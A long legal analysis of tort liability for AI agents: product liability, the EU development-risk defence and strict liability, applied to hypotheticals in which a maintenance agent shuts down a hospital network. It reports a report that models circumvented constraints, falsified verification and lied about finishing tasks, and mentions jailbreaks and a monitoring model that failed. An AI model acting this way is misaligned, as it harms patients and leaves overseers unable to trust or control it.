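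Courts have mostly limited comment k to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and they disagree about how many drugs qualify. Childhood vaccines now have separate statutory protection. A general-purpose agent seems a poor candidate for comment k. A diagnostic model would be a stronger candidate if a doctor chose it for a particular patient, knew its error rate and had nothing better available.

### What an alternative design means for a trained model

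The simplest alternative is a limit or filter around the model. The patients could propose an approval step or a rule that blocks the shutdown command, and an expert could estimate its cost and effect without retraining the model. As in a negligence claim, the patients would still have to prove causation.

A different training method is much harder to prove. The 1998 restatement does not require the claimant to build a prototype, so expert testimony can be enough. But the alternative must not create other dangers that are equal or greater. An agent trained to be reluctant to shut anything down might fail to isolate a hospital's network during a cyberattack. The patients' expert would have to predict how a model that nobody had trained would behave across many situations, and the developer's experts would have far more experience with such training.

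An earlier, weaker model is useful as a comparison because it already exists and has a record, but the developer would reply that it is a different product. In Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk (1974), a federal appeals court refused to compare the crash safety of a Volkswagen microbus with that of an ordinary car, because the microbus's unusual shape gave it more room for passengers and cargo. A court might similarly refuse to compare a capable agent with one that could not do the client's work. But if the earlier model could maintain a hospital network nearly as well, the comparison would be fair, and the developer would have to explain what the extra capability was worth.

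Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for much of what AI developers do. Developers write a system prompt, the model's standing instructions, so a bad one can be a design defect. But an automated search finds the model's weights, and the real complaint may be that the developer tested the result badly. In that case, telling jurors to consider the cost of an alternative design would confuse them. Human monitoring of users is not part of the model's design either. Sharkey argues that choices about training data and testing can support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on design still distorts how jurors weigh those choices.

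This could hurt claimants who allege both defective design and negligence. In Lambert v. General Motors (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if a car's design was not defective, the company could not have designed it negligently. Patients with a strong complaint about testing might therefore want to keep it separate from a weak argument about design.

### Whether courts treat AI as a product

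None of these tests applies unless the agent is a product. The best-known ruling on that question is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with characters on the company's chatbot app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, characters with human mannerisms, and no way for users to exclude indecent content. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

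Garcia has limited authority. According to scenarica, in *the warning label*, Conway ruled only on the allegations, and the case settled, along with others in four states, before an appellate court could review her ruling.

Her distinction would help the hospital's patients, since a command that switches off a network is hard to describe as an idea. The developer would have a stronger argument that it sold a service. The agent did maintenance work that the client might otherwise have hired technicians to do, and may have run entirely on the developer's servers.

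Courts disagree about whether similar software is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects Garcia with federal litigation over social media addiction, in which a judge in California considered the platforms feature by feature. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, however, a California state judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but she let negligence claims continue.

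California's state courts are important because they are hearing the coordinated suits against OpenAI. The proceeding began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Its official title is ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, but coordination only brings the suits before one judge, without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

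A federal ruling on 13 April was also procedural. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit, finding that the family's other suit in state court was not enough reason to do so. In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI says it had no duty to warn, according to Law360. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the claimant's reply that the company cannot rely on the First Amendment.

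Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable, and that different uses need different rules. This seems right for general-purpose models, though it would leave developers and victims unsure for years about which rule applied to them.

### Two bills that would make AI a product

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products under federal law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would weaken the argument that unwanted behaviour is a manufacturing defect. The definition also includes training, testing and auditing, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection.

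For design claims, the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". For warnings, she would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The rule for warnings resembles the one in Feldman, except that in Feldman the manufacturer had the burden of proof.

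The bill also contains a strict liability claim for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". But the bill does not define that condition, and its requirement of an alternative design refers to the claim for failing to take reasonable care. A court would have to decide whether the requirement also applied to the strict liability claim. If it did not, the developer in Case 2 could be liable for a failure that nobody knew how to prevent.

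Bexis objects that, under the bill, breaking a safety statute or regulation would automatically make a product defective, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. He calls this biased, and more aggressive than the new European rules, under which a court only presumes a defect. He also criticises the bill's broad definition of harm. The definition includes financial injury, so the hospital might be able to recover lost revenue that a negligence claim may not cover.

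The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would classify frontier AI models as products and bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Courts would apply the state's existing tests for defects and also consider whether a person could have understood and stopped the model's actions, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security protocols, and whether it tested the model reasonably before release.

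Under the bill, courts would judge these matters by the state of the art at the time. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer whose model fell short of the listed practices. The bill does not define "state of the art", so lawyers could argue about whether it means scientific knowledge, the safest feasible design or what other companies were doing.

Much of this list concerns the developer's conduct, which brings questions of negligence back into product liability. That may be sensible for AI, but it weakens the promise of a claim that does not depend on fault. In Case 2, the developer's testing might well pass. The patients would have a stronger argument if the agent could disable the network before anyone could intervene. The Future of Life Institute would also require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and let courts draw an adverse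 inference from missing records.

### Harm without a sale

Product liability normally requires that someone sold or commercially distributed the product. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can cause harm without doing either. Thieves might steal a model's poorly guarded weights and use the model to kill people. A company might use an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message boards, where the model encourages a man's delusions until he attacks his brother. Negligence can cover both cases even though product liability cannot.

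The law is less clear on free releases. A developer that gives away weights to promote something else it sells may be distributing them commercially. If the developer has no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply. Courts could extend it to these releases, but because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, a hobbyist who put the free model into an app might then have to pay for a defect he had no means of finding.

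Product liability can leave a gap even when the developer sells the agent. Suppose the developer uses a separate model internally to watch for dangerous behaviour, and that model fails to raise an alarm before the hospital's network goes down. The patients would first have to argue that the monitor was part of the product. Negligence law would let them claim directly that the developer had monitored its agent badly.

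The two bills would narrow these gaps to different degrees. The U.S. Senate bill covers developers that build AI for their own use, but its strict liability claim still depends on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". The model bill covers companies that operate a model for themselves and makes the protection of weights relevant to whether a model is defective.

### The four cases as product claims

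Assume that a court treats the agent as a product. The likely results depend on the test.

| | Alternative design | Consumer expectations | Failure to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Developer probably wins | Patients may win | Developer probably wins |
| Case 2 | Depends on whether a limit would have prevented the accident | Patients may win | Patients have a good claim if the client received no warning |
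| Case 3 | Patients win if a fix was available | Patients may win | Patients have a good claim |
| Case 4 | Patients win if a fix was available | Patients may win | Patients very probably win |

In Case 1, the developer's ignorance helps it under the alternative-design test because that test requires the risk to be foreseeable. The patients could again describe the danger broadly, as an agent with too much power over a network, and propose tighter limits. They might not need that argument under the consumer-expectations test, because an ordinary buyer can expect a network to stay on without knowing why it might fail.

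The developer in Case 2 knew that this type of failure existed, so a reasonable developer would have warned the client. If the developer gave a clear warning and no better design was available, the patients would probably lose under the restatement. They would have a better chance in California, where the developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The developer's evidence that no test could find the failure would explain why it did not know more about this model, but would not prove that the agent was worth using in a hospital.

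Surprisingly, the patients in Case 3 might do better with a negligence claim than with a design-defect claim, because a missing test is not a feature of the agent. If the test would have led engineers to repair the agent, the repaired agent is the alternative design. If it would only have persuaded the developer to cancel the release, the patients have a clear complaint about the developer's conduct but may have no safer design to propose. They could still argue that the developer should have known of the danger and warned the client.

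In Case 4, the patients can use the evaluation log to prove the developer's actual knowledge, and the missing warning is probably enough for them to win. Comment k would not help the developer, since it protects only sellers who give proper warnings.

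## The European defence for undiscoverable defects

European law settles several questions that American courts are still debating. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must treat software as a product, and an injured person there does not have to propose a better design. But in most of these countries, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This development-risk defence is the closest European product liability comes to excusing a good-faith failure, although good faith is not part of the test. A company can use the defence without ever having looked for the defect, provided nobody could have found it, and even a careful company can lose it because of research it never read.

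### A compromise between governments

European officials began discussing common product liability rules around 1970, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English High Court judgment on infected blood, recounts what followed. The European Commission first proposed to make a producer liable "whether or not he knew or could have known of the defect". An advisory committee warned in 1979 that the high cost of insuring against unforeseeable risks could inhibit innovation. The Commission argued that, without such liability, consumers would bear the risk of the unknown.

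The governments compromised in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). Under Article 1, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person does not have to prove fault. Under Article 7(e), the producer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Article 15 let any country remove this defence and required the Council to decide, after a review at ten years, whether to repeal it everywhere. The defence remained in the directive, but Luxembourg and Finland removed it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body.

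In 1980, the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium asked for broader protection, with wording based on comment k, the American rule for unavoidably unsafe products, but did not get it. To use the European defence, a developer must therefore show that nobody could have discovered the danger. It is not enough to argue that its model is worth having and that nobody knows how to make it safer.

In *Development risks defence in the digital age*, Izquierdo Grau calls the defence one of the pillars of product liability law. The European Commission kept it in its September 2022 proposal for a new directive. The defence is now Article 11(1)(e) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

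### Whose knowledge counts

Britain put the 1985 directive into national law through the Consumer Protection Act 1987 but changed the wording of the defence. Under section 4(1)(e), the defence depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could win by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because the Act required British courts to follow the directive and the Commission could not point to any British ruling that had departed from it. But the court largely accepted the Commission's strict reading of the directive's defence.

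The European Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge in any field, not just what is standard in the producer's industry. If a university security group had the knowledge to find a certain failure, frontier developers could not defend themselves by showing that none of them looked for it.

The test is also objective. A court presumes that the producer was aware of the state of knowledge at the time, so it does not matter what its engineers had actually read.

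However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. In an example reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the Court, compared an American researcher's study in an international English-language journal with similar work by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to hold a European producer liable because of the Manchurian study. But he also thought one isolated opinion could make a risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed. The Court adopted the accessibility requirement without repeating his example, and left the details to national courts.

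The Manchurian journal is less relevant to AI, because researchers post most of their work online and software can translate it in seconds. Mr Justice Burton, the judge in the blood case, also suggested a more useful example, unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory. A few companies hold much of what is known about how frontier models fail. If one of them discovered a failure and told nobody, a competitor might still be able to use the defence, but the company that found the failure could hardly do so, since its own finding would prove that the defect was discoverable.

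Finally, the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. A developer that knows users can bypass its model's safeguards through prompts cannot establish the defence by proving that no reliable fix exists. The cost of discovery probably does not matter. In the earlier negligence example, a developer could reasonably skip a second test that cost $10 million and saved only $4 million in expected losses. If that test would have revealed the defect, the developer would lose the European defence even though it had taken reasonable care.

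The producer has to prove all of this. A frontier developer would have to prove that no accessible research anywhere would have revealed the defect, in a field where researchers publish thousands of papers a year.

### The infected blood case

This leaves open the question in A v National Blood Authority, which is what happens when a type of defect is known but nobody can tell which products have it. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products since 1 March 1988, mostly during surgery, after childbirth or in treatment for blood disorders. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood transmitted this form of hepatitis, and thought that 1 to 3 per cent of British blood carried it. The blood service did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

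The claimants did not allege negligence. They argued that the blood was defective and that the service had no defence, even if it could not have prevented the infections. The service replied that the infections were unavoidable and that the public could not expect the impossible.

Burton first had to decide whether the blood was defective, which under the 1985 directive meant that it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect. He held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, not just careful testing. Doctors knew about the risk but seldom mentioned it, so the public had never accepted it. He refused to consider whether the service could have prevented the infections, what prevention would have cost, or how useful the blood was. He had heard some twenty days of evidence on those subjects and found that the argument kept turning into one about fault. He acknowledged that excluding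 such evidence was "a tough decision for any common lawyer".

The service then relied on the development-risk defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the infection in the particular bag each patient received. The claimants argued that the defence was unavailable once anyone knew that blood could carry the infection.

The wording of Article 7(e) supported both sides. The service's reading required adding something like "in the product in question", while the claimants' reading required treating the word "defect" as if it were "risk". The service also pointed to a neighbouring defence, for products that were sound when they left the factory, which plainly concerns the individual item.

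Burton based his decision on the directive's purpose, which was to make compensation easier. The defence existed to protect producers from unknown risks, and the blood service's reading would have protected them from known ones too. A producer that knows of a risk and continues to supply the product does so "at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. Burton accepted that a rare flaw might qualify for the defence once, before anyone knew of the problem, but not after that. The service lost even though it had a duty to supply hospitals. A frontier developer is usually free to withhold a model, so its position is weaker.

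Other judges had reasoned similarly. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack missed by seven factory inspections. The producer could not use the defence, because people had long known that such bottles could explode. In an English case about a condom that broke, the judge described a situation very close to Case 2, remarking that the defence should not cover a known kind of defect "merely because there is no test which is able to reveal its existence" every time.

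No higher court reviewed Burton's judgment because the government chose not to appeal. In Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), a minister said that an appeal might have clarified the future liability of health service bodies, but that the government did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

### Judges and scholars who disagreed

Two foreign courts had already allowed the defence for known dangers. In 1999, an Amsterdam court heard the case of a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion because the donor's infection was too recent for screening to detect. The blood supplier estimated the risk at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective, since the public could expect it to be free of HIV, but it accepted the defence because a newer, more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening. The developer in Case 2 would win on that reasoning.

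A year later, Australia's Federal Court rejected a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. Growers knew that oysters could carry it, but could not detect it in the particular oysters they sold. Burton gave both decisions little weight because he doubted that either court had heard the argument about known risks, and because the Australian statute referred more clearly to the goods in question.

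Jane Stapleton, a scholar of product liability, argued in 1994 that the directive seldom imposed more than a negligence standard. She thought the defence seemed to protect producers even from well-known risks, such as hepatitis in donated blood. Burton wrote that he had "confounded her pessimism", but her criticism still has force. Liability cannot make a producer test better for a defect it cannot detect. It can only make the producer supply less, warn people, fund research or buy insurance. Tesauro had accepted this, and wrote that producers could protect themselves against foreseeable risks through research or liability insurance.

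Later English judges rejected another part of Burton's reasoning. In Wilkes v DePuy (2016) and Gee v DePuy (2018), both about artificial hips, High Court judges said that when deciding whether a product is defective, a court may sometimes consider whether the producer could have avoided the danger. These decisions leave Burton's reading of the development-risk defence in place, but may make that reading less important. A developer would not need the defence if it could persuade an English judge that its model was not defective because nobody could have made it safer.

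Burton seems to have the better argument about the defence itself, because his reading fits its history and agrees with the German court. The question is still open elsewhere in Europe. The European Court of Justice did not address it in 1997, and the new directive does not settle it. Its Article 11(1)(e) now refers to whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", which could mean the defect in one item or the defect in general.

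### Known and unknown failures in AI

If courts follow Burton, the defence does not cover Case 2. Like the blood service, the developer knows a type of failure exists, cannot tell whether its own product has it, and supplies the product anyway. The defence covers Case 1 because nobody knew such a failure was possible. It does not cover Cases 3 and 4 under any reading, since a test would have found the defect in Case 3 and did find it in Case 4.

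Many failures of frontier models are already known in this sense. Researchers have documented misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. A developer whose model causes harm in one of these ways could not use the defence just because its own tests had not revealed the problem.

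Doctors knew about the infected blood, and their knowledge defeated the defence. Because patients did not know, the doctors' knowledge did not lower the standard of safety that the public could expect. The developer would be in the same position in the hospital accident, because AI researchers knew about the failure in Case 2 and the patients did not. It would do better with a danger that the public knows and accepts. Most people know that chatbots make things up, so a court might find that nobody can expect one to be right every time, but few people would accept that a maintenance agent may switch off a hospital.

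The developer could reply that models are less alike than bags of blood. The blood service knew that its own supply was infected, whereas the developer knew only that other models had failed in this way, and a new model with different training might not share the problem. This argument is stronger if the failure is rare among models, but infected blood was rare too. If researchers had found the failure in 1 of 50 comparable models, the developer would have reason to think that the next model had about a 2 per cent chance of having it, which is within the range that specialists estimated for infected blood.

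A harder problem is how specific the known risk has to be. Courts face the same difficulty with foreseeability in negligence. No developer could use the defence if knowing that AI models sometimes behave unexpectedly were enough to defeat it, but nearly every developer could use it if researchers had to have predicted the exact commands that disabled the network.

The blood case suggests that a risk can count as known before researchers understand its cause. Scientists did not publish the discovery of the hepatitis C virus until 1989, a year after the earliest infections in the case. Until then they called the illness non-A, non-B hepatitis, because neither of the two viruses they could test for explained it. Burton still treated the risk as known, since specialists knew what kind of harm the blood could do and roughly how often. By the same reasoning, a published finding that agents occasionally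 shut down the systems they maintain would probably make that risk known, even if nobody could explain why it happens.

Speculation is harder to assess, because Tesauro thought one isolated scientific opinion could make a risk foreseeable, and people have speculated online about almost every way an AI system might go wrong. A court would probably require more than a forum post, since the defence concerns knowledge that would have allowed someone to discover the defect. A reasonable test would be whether accessible research would have led a competent engineer to look for this type of failure in this type of system. Even under that test, Case 1 will be uncommon, and it will become rarer as researchers publish more.

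Claimants have one more argument, which could defeat the defence even in Case 1. According to recital 32 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers products that continue to learn, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" is responsible for the resulting harm. The patients could argue that this ability was itself the defect, and that everyone knew the agent had it. But recitals only help courts interpret a directive, and this one concerns how to judge whether a product is defective, not whether the defence applies. The legislators also discussed AI repeatedly and still kept the defence without an exception for it. A court that accepted the patients' argument would in practice create that exception.

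### What the new directive changes

| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear | A product, whether installed or used online |
| Date for judging what was discoverable | When the product went into circulation | Also while the maker still controls the product |
| Proving defect and causation | Claimant proves both | Claimant proves both, with help from rebuttable presumptions |
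| Disclosure of evidence | Left to national law | Defendant must disclose if the claim is plausible |
| Removing the defence | Any country, for all products | Existing exclusions can stay; new ones only for specific products |
| Limit on total liability | Countries could set one | None |

The most important change to the defence is the period it covers. Under the 1985 directive, a producer had to show that the defect was undiscoverable when it put the product into circulation. The new defence also covers the time the product was "within the manufacturer's control", which lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases an agent in March, researchers publish a paper describing a new type of failure in June, and the agent disables the hospital in September. The developer could use the old defence because nobody knew of the failure in March. It probably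 could not use the new one, because it still controlled the agent in June, and so Case 1 would have become Case 2 while the agent was in use.

Article 11(1)(e) joins the release date and the period of control with "or", so a developer might argue that it can choose whichever suits it. Recital 52 suggests otherwise, as it mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, developers will have to keep up with new research for as long as they can update a model, and restrict or repair the model when someone documents a failure that it might share.

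Under the 1985 directive, a producer could also escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. The European Union has removed that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A developer that makes an agent dangerous with a bad update therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the original version was safe. But releasing an improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can repair its agent after an accident without conceding liability.

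Recital 13 covers software that customers use through the cloud, and AI companies count as manufacturers. This avoids the American dispute over whether an agent on the developer's servers is a product or a service. Information, however, is not a product. A command that shuts down a network is clearly more than information, but a chatbot's false or harmful advice might not be.

The new rules also help claimants prove their case. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This is a large change in countries that have nothing like American discovery. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the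 product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a requirement to keep logs. It does the same if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If an agent shuts down a hospital network during routine maintenance, that seems to be an obvious malfunction. The presumption resembles the stronger form of the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan discusses for negligence, since the developer has to rebut it and not just answer it.

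A further presumption applies to complex technology. A claimant who would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to her injury only has to show that it is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that she faces this difficulty. Courts in many European countries normally require a high degree of probability, so a patient who could show a 60 per cent chance that the agent's defect caused her injury might lose without the presumption but win with it.

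None of these presumptions affects the development-risk defence, which the developer always had to prove. In Case 1, the patients could easily establish a defect and causation and still lose if the developer proves that defence.

### Who can claim, and against whom

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not. The patients could recover for physical injuries and medically recognised psychological harm. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or property used only for work, so it would exclude the hospital's lost revenue and damaged equipment. Recovering much of the $2 billion loss might therefore depend on contracts or national negligence law. A health insurer that had paid for the patients' treatment could take over their claims up to the amount it had paid.

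The developer could not use its contract with the client to limit its liability to the patients. A warning would not remove that liability if the agent was otherwise defective. If a malicious user had jailbroken the agent and caused the accident, the developer would still be fully liable to the patients if a defect in the agent contributed to the accident, although it might recover some of the money from the user.

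Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developer supplies it non-commercially. A volunteer who posts a model online is therefore safe from these claims, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product becomes liable for it. A frontier developer that gives away its weights is less clearly exempt. A free product can still be commercial, and a company may give away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people can use the model, so it may not count as open-source software.

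The directive avoids one gap found in American law by treating a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. If a developer uses an unreleased model in its own business in the EU and the model injures someone, the victim can claim even though nobody bought the model. But if thieves take a model's weights before the developer has released or used the model, the developer can generally escape liability by proving that the model was taken without its consent.

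### How countries can remove the defence

In a country that has removed the defence, the patients could win even in Case 1. Article 18 allows a country to remove it in two ways. The country can keep an exclusion it already has if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also create a new exclusion for specific categories of products. The new measure must be proportionate and serve a public interest such as public health or security. Before it takes effect, the country must wait up to six months while the Commission considers whether to issue a non-binding opinion.

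A country that still allows the defence cannot remove it for every product, but it could try to remove it for AI agents that control hospital systems or power grids. This exclusion would be easier to justify than one covering all AI because the category is narrower and the public-health argument is stronger. Whether Finland and Luxembourg keep their general exclusions depends on what they notify by the deadline.

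These choices will affect people in other countries, because frontier developers sell the same models across Europe. EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. After a Case 1 accident, a patient living in a country with an exclusion could receive full compensation, while a patient in a neighbouring country without one received nothing.

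National laws implementing the directive are due on the same day, 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Countries sometimes miss such deadlines, as France did when it implemented the 1985 directive in 1998, ten years late. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so in a country without a new law, the patients would have to rely on the old product liability act. Judges would interpret that act in line with the new directive as far as its wording allowed, but they could not create a new presumption or a right to disclosure. The patients might be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

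Even in countries that implement the new directive on time, the 1985 rules will matter for years, because they still govern products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, whenever the accident happens. A correction in May 2026 closed a one-day gap that would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither directive. An agent released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product. Frontier developers replace their models often, so most agents in use will probably come under the new directive within a year or two.

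### The abandoned directive on fault, and the United Kingdom

In September 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have allowed national courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would in some cases have required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI. This matters most for losses that the product liability directive leaves out, such as the hospital's, and for the patients in Case 1 if the developer proves its defence.

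The United Kingdom has left the EU, so it does not have to adopt the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act still contains the defence in the wording that the European Commission unsuccessfully challenged, and it has none of the new presumptions. The Act covers "goods", and it is uncertain whether that includes software supplied without a physical medium. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025. Until Parliament changes the Act, patients in an English hospital would have to persuade a judge that the agent was a product before Burton's ruling on known risks could help them.

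## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

English law also has a much older rule under which a claimant need not prove fault or a defect. In Rylands v Fletcher, Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired engineers to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath the site and failed to seal them properly. In December 1860, soon after they filled the reservoir, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable in 1868. It approved Mr Justice Blackburn's reasoning that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean unusual.

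Patients in an English hospital could not rely on the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. The House of Lords limited it to foreseeable types of harm in 1994, and in 2003 several of its judges said that it protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury.

American courts had already reached a similar result for blasting. In Hay v. Cohoes Company (1849), New York's highest court held a canal company liable, without proof of carelessness, when its blasting threw debris at a neighbour's house. The court later required proof of negligence if the damage came from vibration rather than flying rock. It dropped that requirement in Spano v. Perini (1969), after contractors set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. The blasting was lawful and useful, but the court thought the real issue was whether the blaster or the neighbour should pay for the damage.

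### The two American tests

The American Law Institute turned these decisions into a general rule. Section 520 of its second restatement of torts lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or possessions
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from common usage
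- whether it is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The last factor gave judges a reason to exempt risky activities they considered valuable. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that this helped shrink the doctrine until very few activities qualified.

Section 20 of the third restatement reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Strict liability then covers only harm that comes from whatever makes the activity dangerous. In Foster v. Preston Mill (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the blaster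 strictly liable because the risk of frightening mink is not one of the things that make blasting dangerous.

The first requirement concerns the residual risk that negligence law leaves with victims. If a court decides that an activity is abnormally dangerous, the developer's honesty and care no longer affect compensation, so the developers in Cases 2, 3 and 4 would owe the patients the same amount. Case 1 is less certain because the risk has to be foreseeable. Good faith would still matter for punitive damages, so the developer in Case 4 could have to pay more. It would probably matter less under Weil's full proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which combines strict liability with wider and more flexible punitive damages.

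Evidence about testing can have opposite effects in negligence and strict liability. In Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that had shipped it strictly liable, because careful handling of the car would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. The developer in Case 3 could argue that an affordable test controls the danger, but it would be admitting that it should have run the test. In Case 2, the developer's best evidence against a negligence claim is that no test could have found the failure, but this also helps to prove that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, which supports strict liability.

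In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) bases his argument on developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that guardrails will always be imperfect. He concludes that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Because many ordinary activities also carry some risk that nobody can remove, the test for strict liability also requires that the remaining risk be highly significant and the activity uncommon.

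### Training, internal use and release

Both requirements depend on how a court describes the activity. "Giving a new frontier agent control of hospital systems" is more dangerous and less common than "running AI models", so the narrower description helps the patients meet both requirements. They could not narrow it further by adding "without proper safeguards", because the activity must be dangerous even when done with reasonable care.

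In the earlier example, the two tests together reduced the chance of the hospital accident to 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. That may not sound highly significant for a single release, but over 100 such releases the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. A court that considers the whole activity is therefore more likely to find the risk highly significant than one that considers a single company's release.

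Training a model seldom injures anyone outside the company. A model on isolated servers is like the water in Rylands's reservoir, and the main dangers are that it escapes or that somebody steals its weights. Few companies train frontier models, so claimants should have little trouble showing that the activity is not in common usage. They would have more difficulty proving that it poses a highly significant risk of physical harm even when the model is carefully contained.

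Developers also use their strongest models inside their own companies, mainly to speed up AI research and to test or monitor other models. Ramakrishnan thinks this may create serious risks as models improve. He quotes a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers said they had seen models circumvent constraints, falsify verification and lie to users about finishing tasks. The report is evidence that developers have not eliminated such behaviour, but it does not prove a highly significant risk of physical harm. A claimant would find it easier to show who carried on the activity when a model is used internally, because the developer is using the model itself and not just selling it.

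Claims over a model's release are harder to win because courts usually refuse to apply the doctrine to sellers. Ramakrishnan cites Burkett v. Freedom Arms, a 1985 Oregon decision that required the danger to be inherent in the activity and not to arise from improper use. The Third Restatement's commentary likewise treats misusing guns as dangerous, but not selling them. This reasoning would protect a developer that publishes its model's weights if a criminal then uses the model in an attack. It is much less convincing for the hospital accident, because nobody misused the agent. If the agent ran on the developer's servers, the developer was also operating it when the network went down.

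A released model may also be in common usage even though only a handful of companies make such models. Under the restatement's commentary, an activity can be in common usage when few companies carry it on, as with electricity lines, which reach almost every home. Developers will argue that this is also true of chatbots. For now, the patients could answer that few hospitals let an agent control their networks, but that answer will weaken as such agents spread.

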